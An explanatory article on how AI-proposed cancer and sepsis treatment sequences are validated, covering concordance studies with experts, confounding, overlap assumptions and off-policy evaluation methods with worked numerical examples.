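# Validating AI-Proposed Treatment Sequences Before Clinicians Rely on Them

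## What a model-proposed treatment sequence is and why it is hard to check

A treatment sequence is an ordered set of treatment decisions for one patient, each of which may depend on what happened before it. A cancer doctor choosing a first drug usually has some idea of what to try when it stops working. An intensive-care doctor changes fluids and blood-pressure drugs every few hours as the patient responds. For about two decades, researchers have built computer systems that propose such sequences. Some learn from the records of past patients. Others are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write plans in ordinary prose. Before a clinician acts on a proposal from either kind of system, someone has to find out whether patients who followed it would do better than patients do now. This is hard mainly because most patients on record received different treatment.

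A patient has non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, and it has spread to other organs. The tumour has no mutation that a targeted drug could exploit, but most of its cells display PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours resist the immune system. Some immunotherapy drugs block this protein's effect. The oncologist can start with immunotherapy alone or add platinum-based chemotherapy to it. Most such tumours eventually grow again, which oncologists call progression, and the patient then needs a second treatment.

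### Pathways, sequences and policies

Many hospitals already cover this patient with a clinical pathway, a written plan of the preferred treatment steps for patients with the same condition. American hospitals began to use pathways in the 1980s, and the term has been used loosely ever since. *What is a clinical pathway?* (Lawal, Rotter and colleagues, 2016) cites a count of 37 definitions and uses four criteria for a systematic review. A pathway is a structured plan for a team from several disciplines, turns guidelines or evidence into local practice, sets out steps with time frames or conditions for moving on, and aims to standardise care for a specific population.

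In cancer care, pathways began as preferred orders of drug regimens, according to *A Decade of Progress* (2025), a history in the *Journal of Clinical Pathways*. A pathway usually narrows a guideline's list of acceptable options for a situation to a preferred one. The insurers who ran some of the early programmes weighed cost alongside efficacy and tolerability. For the lung cancer patient, a pathway might name immunotherapy alone if at least half the tumour cells display PD-L1, then platinum chemotherapy if the cancer progresses.

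A policy is stricter than a pathway because it gives a treatment for every patient history, including the awkward ones that a pathway leaves to the clinician's judgement. Statisticians call it a dynamic treatment regime, which Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define as a series of decision rules, one per decision point. With two decisions, let L1 be what the oncologist knows at the start, A1 the first treatment, L2 what the oncologist knows at progression, A2 the second treatment and Y the final outcome, such as months of survival. The policy d consists of two rules, d1 and d2. Rule d1 uses L1 to choose the first treatment, and d2 uses L1, A1 and L2 to choose the second. The policy's value, E[Y*(d)], is the average outcome if everyone in the population followed it. The asterisk marks a potential outcome, which is the outcome a patient would have had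 under the policy, whether or not the patient followed it.

Two patients treated under the same policy can have different treatment sequences. For example, both may start on immunotherapy, but when their disease progresses, one is still fit enough for chemotherapy while the other is too frail and receives care for symptoms only. The distinction between a policy and a sequence matters for checking because a policy can be evaluated by its average outcome across patients, whereas one patient's plan produces only one outcome, which is weak evidence about the plan.

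### Policies from records and plans from language models

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that learn a policy by maximising total reward over a series of decisions. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts in clinical terms. The state is the patient's recorded condition, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the treatment. The reward is the number the designers build the system to maximise, such as survival at 90 days, and choosing it well is a separate problem. The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

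One common method, Q-learning, works backwards from the last decision. For the lung cancer patient, the program would first use the records to predict, at progression, how long patients would live on each second drug, and keep the best prediction. It would then predict how long patients would live on each first drug if that best second choice followed. Wang and Tom apply the method to 500 simulated patients, and the resulting policy is to treat at the first decision if a certain measurement is below about 204 and at the second if it is below about 312. They warn that a badly specified model at either step can produce the wrong policy, and an error at the last step passes into the first.

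Lung cancer provides a simple real example. In *Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Bozcuk, Sert and colleagues (2025) collected data on 481 patients with EGFR gene mutations from 14 centres and kept the 318 with complete data and enough follow-up. Their system chooses between an older and a newer generation of targeted drug, used either first-line or later, which gives four possible actions. Its reward depends on whether a patient stays free of progression for a year. The system mostly recommends the newer drugs, partly because Bozcuk and colleagues adjusted the reward to favour them, citing earlier research that linked them to longer progression-free survival. They preferred the system to a conventional classifier because it scored 0.80 against 0.73 on the area under the curve, a measure of how well scores separate two groups of patients. This measure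 does not estimate how long patients would have stayed free of progression if they had followed the system's advice.

A language model usually proposes a treatment plan without a reward that defines what the plan should achieve. In *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, for example, the model writes a recommendation from facts such as stage, tissue type, molecular profile and general fitness. It produces text that its training made likely, and nobody has specified whether the plan should lengthen life, reduce side effects or save money, or how to weigh these goals.

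One exception is *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model on the records of colon cancer patients with an explicit reward. A second model acts as judge and gives up to five points each for gathering the right information, choosing the right regimen and reasoning soundly, all judged against what the patient's own oncologist documented. A perfect score therefore means that the model reproduced the oncologist's decision, and the reward does not take into account how the patient fared.

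Free-text recommendations are also hard to evaluate against patient records. Suppose an analyst has the records of a thousand lung cancer patients and wants to know how a proposed policy would have done. Standard methods compare how likely the policy was to choose the treatment each patient received with how likely clinicians were to choose it. The clinicians' probabilities come from current practice, meaning the treatment choices recorded in the data (called the behaviour policy in the technical literature). A reinforcement-learning policy assigns probabilities to a fixed list of treatments, so the analyst can use those directly. A written recommendation is one sample of text, and the next sample may differ, so a single recommendation doesn't provide the probabilities the comparison needs.

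*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by restricting its model to 25 combinations of fluid dose and blood-pressure drug dose, whose probabilities can be computed exactly. The model therefore cannot propose a treatment outside that list. A separately trained language model writes the rationale after the choice is final, so the rationale cannot influence the treatment. Pei and colleagues warn that readers can mistake a justification produced together with a recommendation for evidence of benefit.

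### Why checking a plan differs from checking a diagnosis

If a model says that a shadow on a scan is cancer, a biopsy can usually settle the matter, but no comparable test exists for a treatment plan. Chen and colleagues observe that work on clinical reinforcement learning has concentrated on diagnosis for this reason. They also observe that several plans may be defensible for the same patient, since oncologists weigh efficacy, toxicity, feasibility and the patient's wishes. The documented treatment records one oncologist's decision, which is some evidence that the choice was reasonable but very little evidence that it was the best.

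The patient's outcome does not show whether another treatment would have worked better, because each patient goes through only one course. If a patient starts on immunotherapy alone and lives fourteen months, no record shows how long that patient would have lived on the combination. A model that accurately predicts which patients will do badly can still be useless for choosing their treatment. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk of a bad outcome under existing care from the difference that a change of treatment would make. It cites an analysis of ten randomised trials of the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab, in which researchers built a score for patients' prognosis and tested whether it also identified those who gained more from the drug. In most of the trials, the score showed no stable relation to benefit.

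A further complication is that early choices change which later choices arise. When the cancer progresses, a patient who began with immunotherapy alone has not yet tried platinum chemotherapy, while one who began with the combination has already had it and may still have side effects from it. Some patients die before there is a second decision. A first drug that shrinks tumours quickly could still be the worse first choice if it leaves patients too weak for the next treatment, so nobody can evaluate a sequence by scoring each step separately and adding up the scores.

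Clinicians' choices also introduce confounding by indication, the bias that arises when sicker patients are given different treatments. Consider a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half with extensive disease and half with limited disease. Suppose that immunotherapy alone and immunotherapy combined with chemotherapy work equally well, so that 40% of patients with extensive disease and 70% of those with limited disease survive a year on either. To treat extensive disease more aggressively, oncologists give the combination to 80 of the patients with extensive disease and only 20 of those with limited disease. Of the 100 patients on the combination, 46 survive (32 with extensive disease and 14 with limited disease). Of the 100 on immunotherapy alone, 64 survive (8 and 56). The combination looks 18 percentage points worse even though it has no effect on survival relative to immunotherapy alone.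 If the oncologists had instead reserved chemotherapy for patients fit enough to tolerate it, the combination would have looked better than it is.

An analyst who knows the extent of disease can compare similar patients at the first treatment decision. The second decision is harder to analyse because the patient's fitness at progression influences the choice of second drug, so the analyst has to account for it. But that fitness is also partly a result of the first drug, and simply holding it equal when comparing first drugs removes some of the effect under study. Randomising the first drug does not solve this problem. The systematic review *Application of causal inference methods in the analyses of randomised controlled trials* explains that second-line treatment in cancer trials commonly depends on the response to the first, and that researchers need special methods to compare whole sequences.

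### Three assumptions behind any answer from records

If certain conditions hold, records can still show how a policy would perform. Wang and Tom state these conditions formally, and three of them matter most in practice.

The treatments must be well defined. "Immunotherapy, then chemotherapy" has to mean the same drugs, number of cycles, definition of progression, and rule for stopping in both the policy and the records. Otherwise, the outcomes of patients who received that course can't show what the policy's version would do. Hospital data are often vaguer than they look, since an entry may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient received it.

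The data must have overlap, also called positivity or support, which means that patients like this one sometimes received the proposed treatment. Overlap has to hold at every step, and it shrinks quickly as decisions accumulate. If clinicians agree with a policy's first choice for 40% of patients and with its second for 25% of those, only one patient in ten has followed the policy through both decisions. With ten decisions and a 50% chance of agreement at each, fewer than one in a thousand has followed it throughout. A statistical model can fill the gap by extrapolation, as Wang and Tom note, but the answer then depends on the model's form rather than on patients who had the treatment.

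At every step, the choice of drug must also be unrelated to how patients were likely to fare, among those whose records look the same. An oncologist breaks this assumption by seeing a patient struggle to cross the room and picking the gentler drug without writing down why. Analysts can check overlap by counting patients, but they cannot check this assumption from the same records, because the records lack the information that would show it was broken.

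Wang and Tom add a fourth condition, that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is usually a safe assumption for cancer drugs. Their tutorial also assumes for simplicity that nobody dies or drops out before the end of follow-up. That is never true in advanced lung cancer, so an analysis has to account for deaths and dropouts explicitly.

### The evidence ladder

No single study settles all of this, so validation needs several kinds of evidence. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yunfan Zhao, 2026) arranges them in six rungs. Each rung depends on those below it but does not replace them. The examples in the last column apply the rungs to the lung cancer patient.

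| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the formal problem match the clinical one? | Oncologists and patients judge whether a year without progression is the right goal |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Analysts count who received each order of drugs and list the reasons for treatment missing from the data |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several estimates, with their uncertainty, against current practice and simple rules |
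| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | The same estimates for frail patients, another hospital or a different reward |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in real clinical work? | A silent trial, then a controlled one |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Monitoring as new drugs replace old ones |

Target trial emulation, which belongs on the identification rung, means analysing observational records according to the protocol of the randomised trial one would have liked to run. Zhao and colleagues' immunotherapy review sketches such a protocol for the choice between immunotherapy alone and the combination, with follow-up starting at the first treatment decision. Including only patients with two completed cycles and a follow-up scan would exclude everyone who died early and make the drug look better than it is.

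Estimation is mostly done by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under current practice to estimate the outcomes of a proposed policy. One version gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy. Its weakness is that the effective sample size can be a small fraction of the number of patients on file. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted data. Another version, fitted Q-evaluation, works backwards from the last decision as Q-learning does, but predicts future reward under the proposed policy instead of under the best available choice.

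The fifth rung is silent running, or shadow mode, in which the system runs on live patient data but the treating clinicians don't see its advice. This can reveal missing inputs and absurd recommendations, but patients' outcomes still reflect the care their clinicians chose without it.

Zhao argues firmly that a good score on historical data is not evidence of better care, and finds many studies on the lower rungs and few on the upper ones. The ladder comes from a targeted narrative review of work up to 2025. The review pools no results, and the order of the rungs rests on argument rather than measurement. The ladder was designed with reinforcement learning in mind and has no separate rung for agreement with experts, a test researchers have often used for plans written by language models.

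## Agreement with experts and guidelines

Researchers give a system a set of cases, usually written summaries of real patients, and compare its treatment plans with those of experts or guidelines. The result is a concordance rate, the percentage of cases in which they agree. The researchers don't need to know what happened to the patients, so they can finish a study without years of follow-up.

An AI-proposed plan can be compared with a guideline, with the recorded decision of a tumour board (a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists settle a cancer patient's treatment), or with the opinion of expert raters who don't know which plans came from a computer. The same plan can score differently against each. Suppose a guideline accepts immunotherapy either alone or with chemotherapy for the lung cancer patient described above, and the hospital's board chose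 immunotherapy alone. A system that proposes the combination agrees with the guideline but not with the board, and a rater might call its plan an acceptable alternative. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) scored ChatGPT's recommendations for treatment after surgery separately against guidelines and against the tumour board, in 30 patients with pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer.

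### How disagreement among experts limits the score

Experts often disagree because several treatments may be reasonable for the same patient, as Parsons notes in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* tested four models from 2025 on such disagreements. It compared their answers to 81 questions with the votes of 70 breast cancer specialists at that year's St. Gallen conference. Between 61 and 69 specialists voted on each question.

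Suppose 70% of an expert panel prefer one treatment and 30% prefer another. A model that always chooses the majority's treatment will agree with a randomly chosen panellist 70% of the time, and no model can do better. A model that chooses the way a random panellist does will agree with another panellist only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This model is as good as the experts, but it scores low because they disagree with each other.

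Chance can also inflate a score. If a board and a model each recommend chemotherapy for 80% of patients, they will agree on 68% of them even if their choices are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In this example, an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.375. A weighted kappa also gives partial credit when the two choices are close but not identical.

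### MYCIN's antibiotic choices

The best-known early study of this kind tested MYCIN, a Stanford program that chose antibiotics using rules drawn from infectious disease specialists' experience. An unblinded test on bloodstream infections had given encouraging results, but the raters could have been biased and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore designed a blinded test on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and reported it in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

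A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's files. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the microbe. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case, then put them all in a standard format and shuffled them. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions each wrote their own recommendation for every case and rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable.

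| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (of 80) | Cases accepted by most raters (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable microbe (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
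| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 65% against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. A statistical test showed that ratings differed among the ten prescribers, but this does not prove that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, who trailed it by two ratings out of 80.

MYCIN's score of 65% was higher than any human prescriber's, and much of the shortfall from 100% came from disagreement among the raters. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin, as did four of the eight raters. The other four had added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as not acceptable, so MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval. Yu and colleagues thought that more routine cases would have produced more consensus, so the choice of cases also affects the score.

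Unusually for a study of this kind, the MYCIN evaluation could also compare prescriptions with the microbes that laboratories eventually identified. The medical student had the lowest expert rating and missed the most infections. But Faculty 5, who had the second-lowest rating, never missed a treatable microbe, while three prescribers with ratings of 60% or more each missed one. The raters had reasons to consider more than the microbe. The doctors who treated the patients never missed one either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Even so, the comparison shows that expert approval and effective treatment can differ, at least in a sample of ten.

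### Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s, researchers ran concordance studies on a commercial product, IBM's Watson for Oncology. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system, which sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Studies commonly counted a match when the tumour board's choice fell into either of the first two groups, which is an easier test than naming the one treatment the board chose.

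IBM-supported studies reported concordance as high as 96%, while some other hospitals found much lower rates. Results varied even within one disease. The review *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* cites rates of 66.9% and 91% for two groups of colorectal cancer patients. Concordance also varied by country and cancer type. In China, it was high for ovarian cancer and very low for stomach cancer, partly because Chinese oncologists preferred different drugs.

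A low concordance rate could not show whether Watson's advice was bad or whether advice based on one New York hospital's practice did not suit patients elsewhere. Watson linked its recommendations to published research but did not show how it weighed one study against another, so an oncologist who disagreed with a recommendation could not easily tell why Watson had made it. Even high concordance did not keep Watson for Oncology on the market, and IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022.

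### Language models and tumour boards

In 2023, a team from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tested ChatGPT's cancer treatment recommendations against American guidelines. The team wrote 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancers and phrased each in four ways, according to AuntMinnie's *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?* Three oncologists scored the 104 answers on five criteria, and the majority view became the final score. ecancer's *ChatGPT shows limited ability to recommend guidelines based cancer treatments* reports that about a third of the cases produced a recommendation that conflicted with the guidelines. The wrong advice often appeared alongside correct advice in the same answer, which made it harder to notice.

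Later results vary too widely to summarise in a single figure. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, includes 15 studies of language models. For ChatGPT-3.5 on breast cancer alone, it lists agreement of 16%, 35 to 50%, 50% and 83%. ChatGPT-4 scored 60% in one breast cancer study and 90% in another. Some studies scored each answer as a match or a mismatch. Others used a graded scale, and one of these reported an average of 4.08, which cannot be converted into a percentage of matching plans.

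Most of these breast cancer studies also had only 20 cases. If a model agrees with the board on 12 of 20 patients, the score is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded comparison of DeepSeek V3.1 and ChatGPT-5 with senior oncologists, using the records of 213 patients. With that many patients, the interval around 60% would be about 53% to 66%. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the score still measures agreement with those particular oncologists.

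What the model can look up also matters. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* compared Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model with access to guidelines, with MedGemma, a medical model without it. Gemini agreed with the tumour board more often. Because the models differed in both training and access to guidelines, the study can't separate their effects, as its conclusions acknowledge. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that answers also change with the wording of the prompt and with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. A concordance rate therefore applies to one model with one prompt and one set of settings, and a hospital that changes any of these needs to measure it again.

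Evidence is mixed on whether agreement falls as cases become more complicated, as reviewers often expect. According to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, agreement is easier to achieve in early, straightforward disease than in recurrent disease, where earlier treatments, organ function and the patient's goals all affect the choice. But in pooled results for breast cancer decision-support systems, agreement was higher in stages III and IV (84%) than in stages I and II (73%). Advanced cancer may sometimes leave fewer options to disagree about. Recurrence differs from stage, though, because the patient has already been treated, and that history makes sequencing difficult.

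### AMIE and management over several visits

Most of these studies test a single decision, but Google's AMIE, a research system built on its Gemini language models, has undergone a longer test. In AMIE, one component talks with the patient by text and another plans the care. The planner searches a library of 627 guideline documents, reads about six of them for a typical case, drafts four plans and merges them into one with citations.

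*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios from five specialties. Patient actors went through each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each scenario had three visits about two days apart, and new information emerged at each visit, so AMIE and the physicians had to revise their plans. Specialist physicians rated AMIE's overall management as non-inferior to that of the primary care physicians, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. They also rated AMIE's treatments and investigations as more precise and its plans as closer to the guidelines.

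This is better evidence about sequences than a single answer to a case summary, because it tests whether the system updates its advice as the case develops. It is limited as evidence of benefit for two reasons. Palepu and colleagues based the scenarios on British guidelines and designed AMIE to consult guidelines, so a high score for following them partly confirms that the design worked. The patients were also actors whose progress between visits came from the scenario, so it could not show whether AMIE's treatment would have helped a sick person. Palepu and colleagues also tested knowledge of medicines with multiple-choice questions drawn from American and British drug references. AMIE and the physicians both did better when they could look things up, and AMIE did better than the physicians on the harder questions.

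AMIE has since interviewed patients at a real primary care clinic before their appointments. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), its management plans were similar to the physicians' in safety and appropriateness but needed work on practicality and cost. The comparison favoured the physicians because they had more information, including AMIE's conversation with the patient. The study tested whether the system could work in a clinic. It had no control group, and human supervisors monitored patients' safety, so it can't establish that patients would do as well on AMIE's plans.

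### Errors within a step and across steps

A rater who knows the patient's condition can catch some errors by reading a single line of a plan. For example, a system may propose a drug the patient is allergic to, or a targeted drug for a tumour that lacks the drug's target.

Other errors appear only when someone reads the steps together. For the lung cancer patient, a plan might start with immunotherapy plus platinum chemotherapy and then name platinum chemotherapy as the treatment after progression. Each choice could appear on a guideline's list, but the patient would already have had the second treatment as part of the first. A tumour-board comparison can easily miss this, because the model usually receives a case summary listing the patient's past treatments and proposes the next step. Its second-line choice then follows the clinicians' first-line choice, and nobody tests whether it fits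 with the first-line treatment the model would have chosen.

A plan can also omit a stopping rule. If a guideline limits a drug to two years, a plan with the right drug but no stopping point will still match the guideline on the choice of drug. The omission lowers the score only if the researchers listed stopping as a separate item. In tests of ChatGPT-4o on American rectal cancer guidelines, the few errors clustered at decision points with several conditions and steps.

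An outdated guideline can affect the whole course of treatment. NCCN (2026), an alliance of American cancer centres, says it updates its widely used guidelines throughout the year. A model trained before a change may recommend the old first treatment and then the second treatment that used to follow it, producing a plan that is consistent but out of date. The Boston researchers used guidelines from 2021 as their reference because ChatGPT's training data ended that year. This was a fair test of what the model had learned, but patients treated in 2023 needed that year's guidelines.

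Small disagreement rates add up over a sequence. If each of five decisions has a 90% chance of matching the reference, and mismatches are independent, the whole plan will match only 59% of the time. Two studies of the same system could therefore report very different results, one giving 90% agreement per decision and the other 59% agreement per plan.

Systems that perform several steps themselves, such as retrieving evidence and querying records, can go wrong in more places. Their risks, according to the gynaecological review, include losing track of the patient's history and failing to recover from a mistaken intermediate step. Researchers now test these systems for concordance too, and *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) covers one such test in blood cancers. Agreement on the final recommendation doesn't show that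 the agent reached it by sound steps, which matters when the next patient's case differs slightly.

*Artificial Intelligence Accurately Matches Expert Algorithms in Cancer* (2026), a November article on the news site Bioengineer.org, reports that AI could match expert recommendations and reliably update clinical pathways for cancer pain, fatigue and depression. Here too, the reported errors were omissions rather than unsafe advice.

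Omissions can harm patients even when a pathway contains no unsafe advice. If a depression pathway leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts, a clinician who relies on it could miss an emergency, whereas leaving out a sentence of background would do little harm. To judge the result, readers need to know which steps were missing and what would have happened to patients who needed them. Omissions also tend to be harder to spot than a wrong drug, because the reviewer has to remember what should have been there.

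### Does agreement show that a plan is safe?

Those who treat concordance as evidence of safety argue that a group of experienced doctors will recognise a dangerous plan, and this is partly right. The medical student's scores in the MYCIN study show that raters can pick out a weak prescriber, and the ChatGPT-3.5 results revealed advice that nobody should have followed. Low agreement, after allowing for how much the experts disagree among themselves, is a good reason to investigate a system before taking it any further.

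High agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 patients each have two possible treatments, one better than the other, and their doctors chose the better one for 80. A system that copies the doctors agrees with them 100% of the time and repeats all 20 mistakes. A system that always picks the better treatment agrees with them only 80% of the time. A third system that repeats the 20 mistakes and also picks the worse treatment for 20 other patients agrees 80% of the time too, but it is wrong for 40 patients. In a concordance study, the second and third systems would be indistinguishable, and both would rank below the one that copies the doctors.

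The reference decisions may themselves be wrong. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) cites mistaken tumour-board decisions in 4 to 47% of cases and changes of plan in 12 to 64%. The wide ranges suggest that the underlying studies defined mistakes very differently, and a change of plan can be a sensible response to new information. But even the low end means that some recorded decisions were wrong. A system trained to reproduce recorded decisions, like Chen and colleagues' colon cancer model, could score well partly by learning those mistakes.

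Defenders of concordance reply that many guideline recommendations rest on randomised trials, not just doctors' opinions, so the trials' evidence also supports the recommendations of a system that follows the guidelines. This reply is strong where a trial compared the proposed treatment with the alternative in similar patients. If several trials show that a drug prolongs life in a particular cancer, a system that recommends it for that cancer does not need a new trial to show that the drug works.

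Agreement with guidelines is weaker evidence for a whole treatment sequence than for a single treatment. NCCN describes its guidelines as both evidence-based and driven by expert consensus, and the balance differs between recommendations. A trial of a first-line drug usually lets the treating doctors choose the second-line treatment, so two recommendations can each rest on a good trial even though nobody has tested the treatments in that order. Trials also tend to enrol fitter patients than clinics see, and a frail patient on a third treatment may differ greatly from the patients in any trial.

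The value of agreement depends on what the system is for. If a hospital wants a language model to apply existing guidelines consistently, agreement with a current guideline measures most of what the hospital needs to know, as long as someone also checks the plan as a whole. A reinforcement-learning policy meant to improve survival over current practice has to depart from that practice for some patients, and only evidence about those patients' outcomes can show whether the departures help.

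## Estimating a sequence's outcomes from past records

Off-policy evaluation lets researchers estimate a policy's outcomes before clinicians use it for any patient. They can weight the patients on record, predict outcomes with regression, or combine the two. Each method depends on well-defined treatments, overlap and no unrecorded confounders, as described earlier.

### Weighting patients whose treatment matched

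Suppose clinicians choose between drug A and drug B at two decisions. Each time, they choose B for 20% of patients, regardless of the patient's condition, while a proposed policy always chooses B. Of 1,000 patients on record, about 200 received B first, and about 40 of those received it again. Only these 40 received the treatment the policy would have chosen at both decisions, so each counts as about 25 patients in the estimate.

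Importance weighting arrives at the same 25 with a formula. At each step, the analyst takes the treatment the patient received and divides the policy's probability of choosing it by current practice's probability of choosing it. The patient's weight w is the product of these ratios over all steps t:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here s is the patient's recorded condition, a is the treatment received, π is the proposed policy and μ is current practice. A patient who received B twice has a weight of (1 ÷ 0.2) × (1 ÷ 0.2) = 25. A patient who received A at either step has a weight of zero, because the policy never chooses A. The policy's estimated value is then the weighted reward R, averaged over all n patients on record:

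V = (sum of w × R) ÷ n

If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and 32 of the 40 matching patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 25 × 32 ÷ 1,000, or 80%.

Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this estimate is unbiased (right on average over many samples) if the analyst knows the treatment probabilities under current practice. The estimate from a single sample can still be far off. If chance had produced 50 matching patients with the same survival rate, 40 would have survived and ten would have died, but the estimated survival rate would have been 100%.

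Weighted importance sampling fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

V = (sum of w × R) ÷ (sum of w)

With 50 matching patients, the estimate is 80% again. The weighted form has a small bias that disappears as the number of patients grows, but its estimates vary much less from sample to sample.

Hospitals don't record the probability of each treatment, so the analyst has to estimate it with a model of clinicians' choices. Errors in this model multiply at each step. If clinicians chose B 25% of the time and the model estimated 20%, each matching patient's weight would be about 1.6 times too large after two steps and about nine times too large after ten.

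The effective sample size shows how much information the weighted patients carry:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

In the example, the effective sample size is (40 × 25)² ÷ (40 × 25²) = 40. The survival estimate of 80% is therefore about as precise as one from 40 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size further. If 39 of the patients had a weight of 1 and the other had a weight of 100, it would be about 2.

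Longer sequences leave very few matching patients. The table gives the expected number, out of 1,000, who received the policy's choice at every step.

| Chance that clinicians make the policy's choice at each step | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 31 | 1 |
| 80% | 800 | 640 | 328 | 107 |

At 20%, a registry would need almost ten million patients to contain one who received B ten times in a row.

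Intensive care often involves many treatment decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) divided the stays of sepsis patients into four-hour intervals, with a choice of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses at each. Of the 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received every treatment that the learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, since a short stay leaves fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

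Jiang and Li also describe a stepwise version, which weights each reward only by the decisions made before it. This helps when rewards arrive during treatment, as they might for blood sugar control in diabetes, but makes no difference when the only reward is survival at the end.

### Working backwards from the last decision

Fitted Q-evaluation can also learn from patients who followed the policy for only part of the way. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a series of ordinary regressions. The first regression covers the last decision and predicts the reward from the patient's condition and treatment. The analyst uses it to predict each patient's reward under the treatment the policy would choose. That prediction becomes part of the outcome in the regression for the decision before, and so on back to the start:

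Qₜ(s, a) = expected value of rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(next condition), given condition s and treatment a

Vₜ(s) = sum over treatments a of π(a | s) × Qₜ(s, a)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and V is zero after the last step. The policy's estimated value is the average of V₁ over the patients' starting conditions.

In the example of drugs A and B, patients are either stable or worse by the second decision. Among those who then receive B, 90% of stable patients and 60% of worse patients survive. Of the 200 patients who received B first, 140 (70%) are stable at the second decision and 60 (30%) are worse. The estimated survival under the policy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81%.

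The survival rates at the second decision come from all 200 patients who received B then, although 160 of them had started on A. This makes the estimate more precise than one from the other 40 alone, but it assumes that "stable" means the same after A as after B. If B gradually damages the kidneys and the analyst's summary of the patient leaves out kidney function, the estimate will understate the danger of a second course of B.

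The choice of summary can greatly change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy from them. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove for a single decision that if summarized data merge patient histories that need different weights, the policy's value can be impossible to determine, however many patients the data contain.

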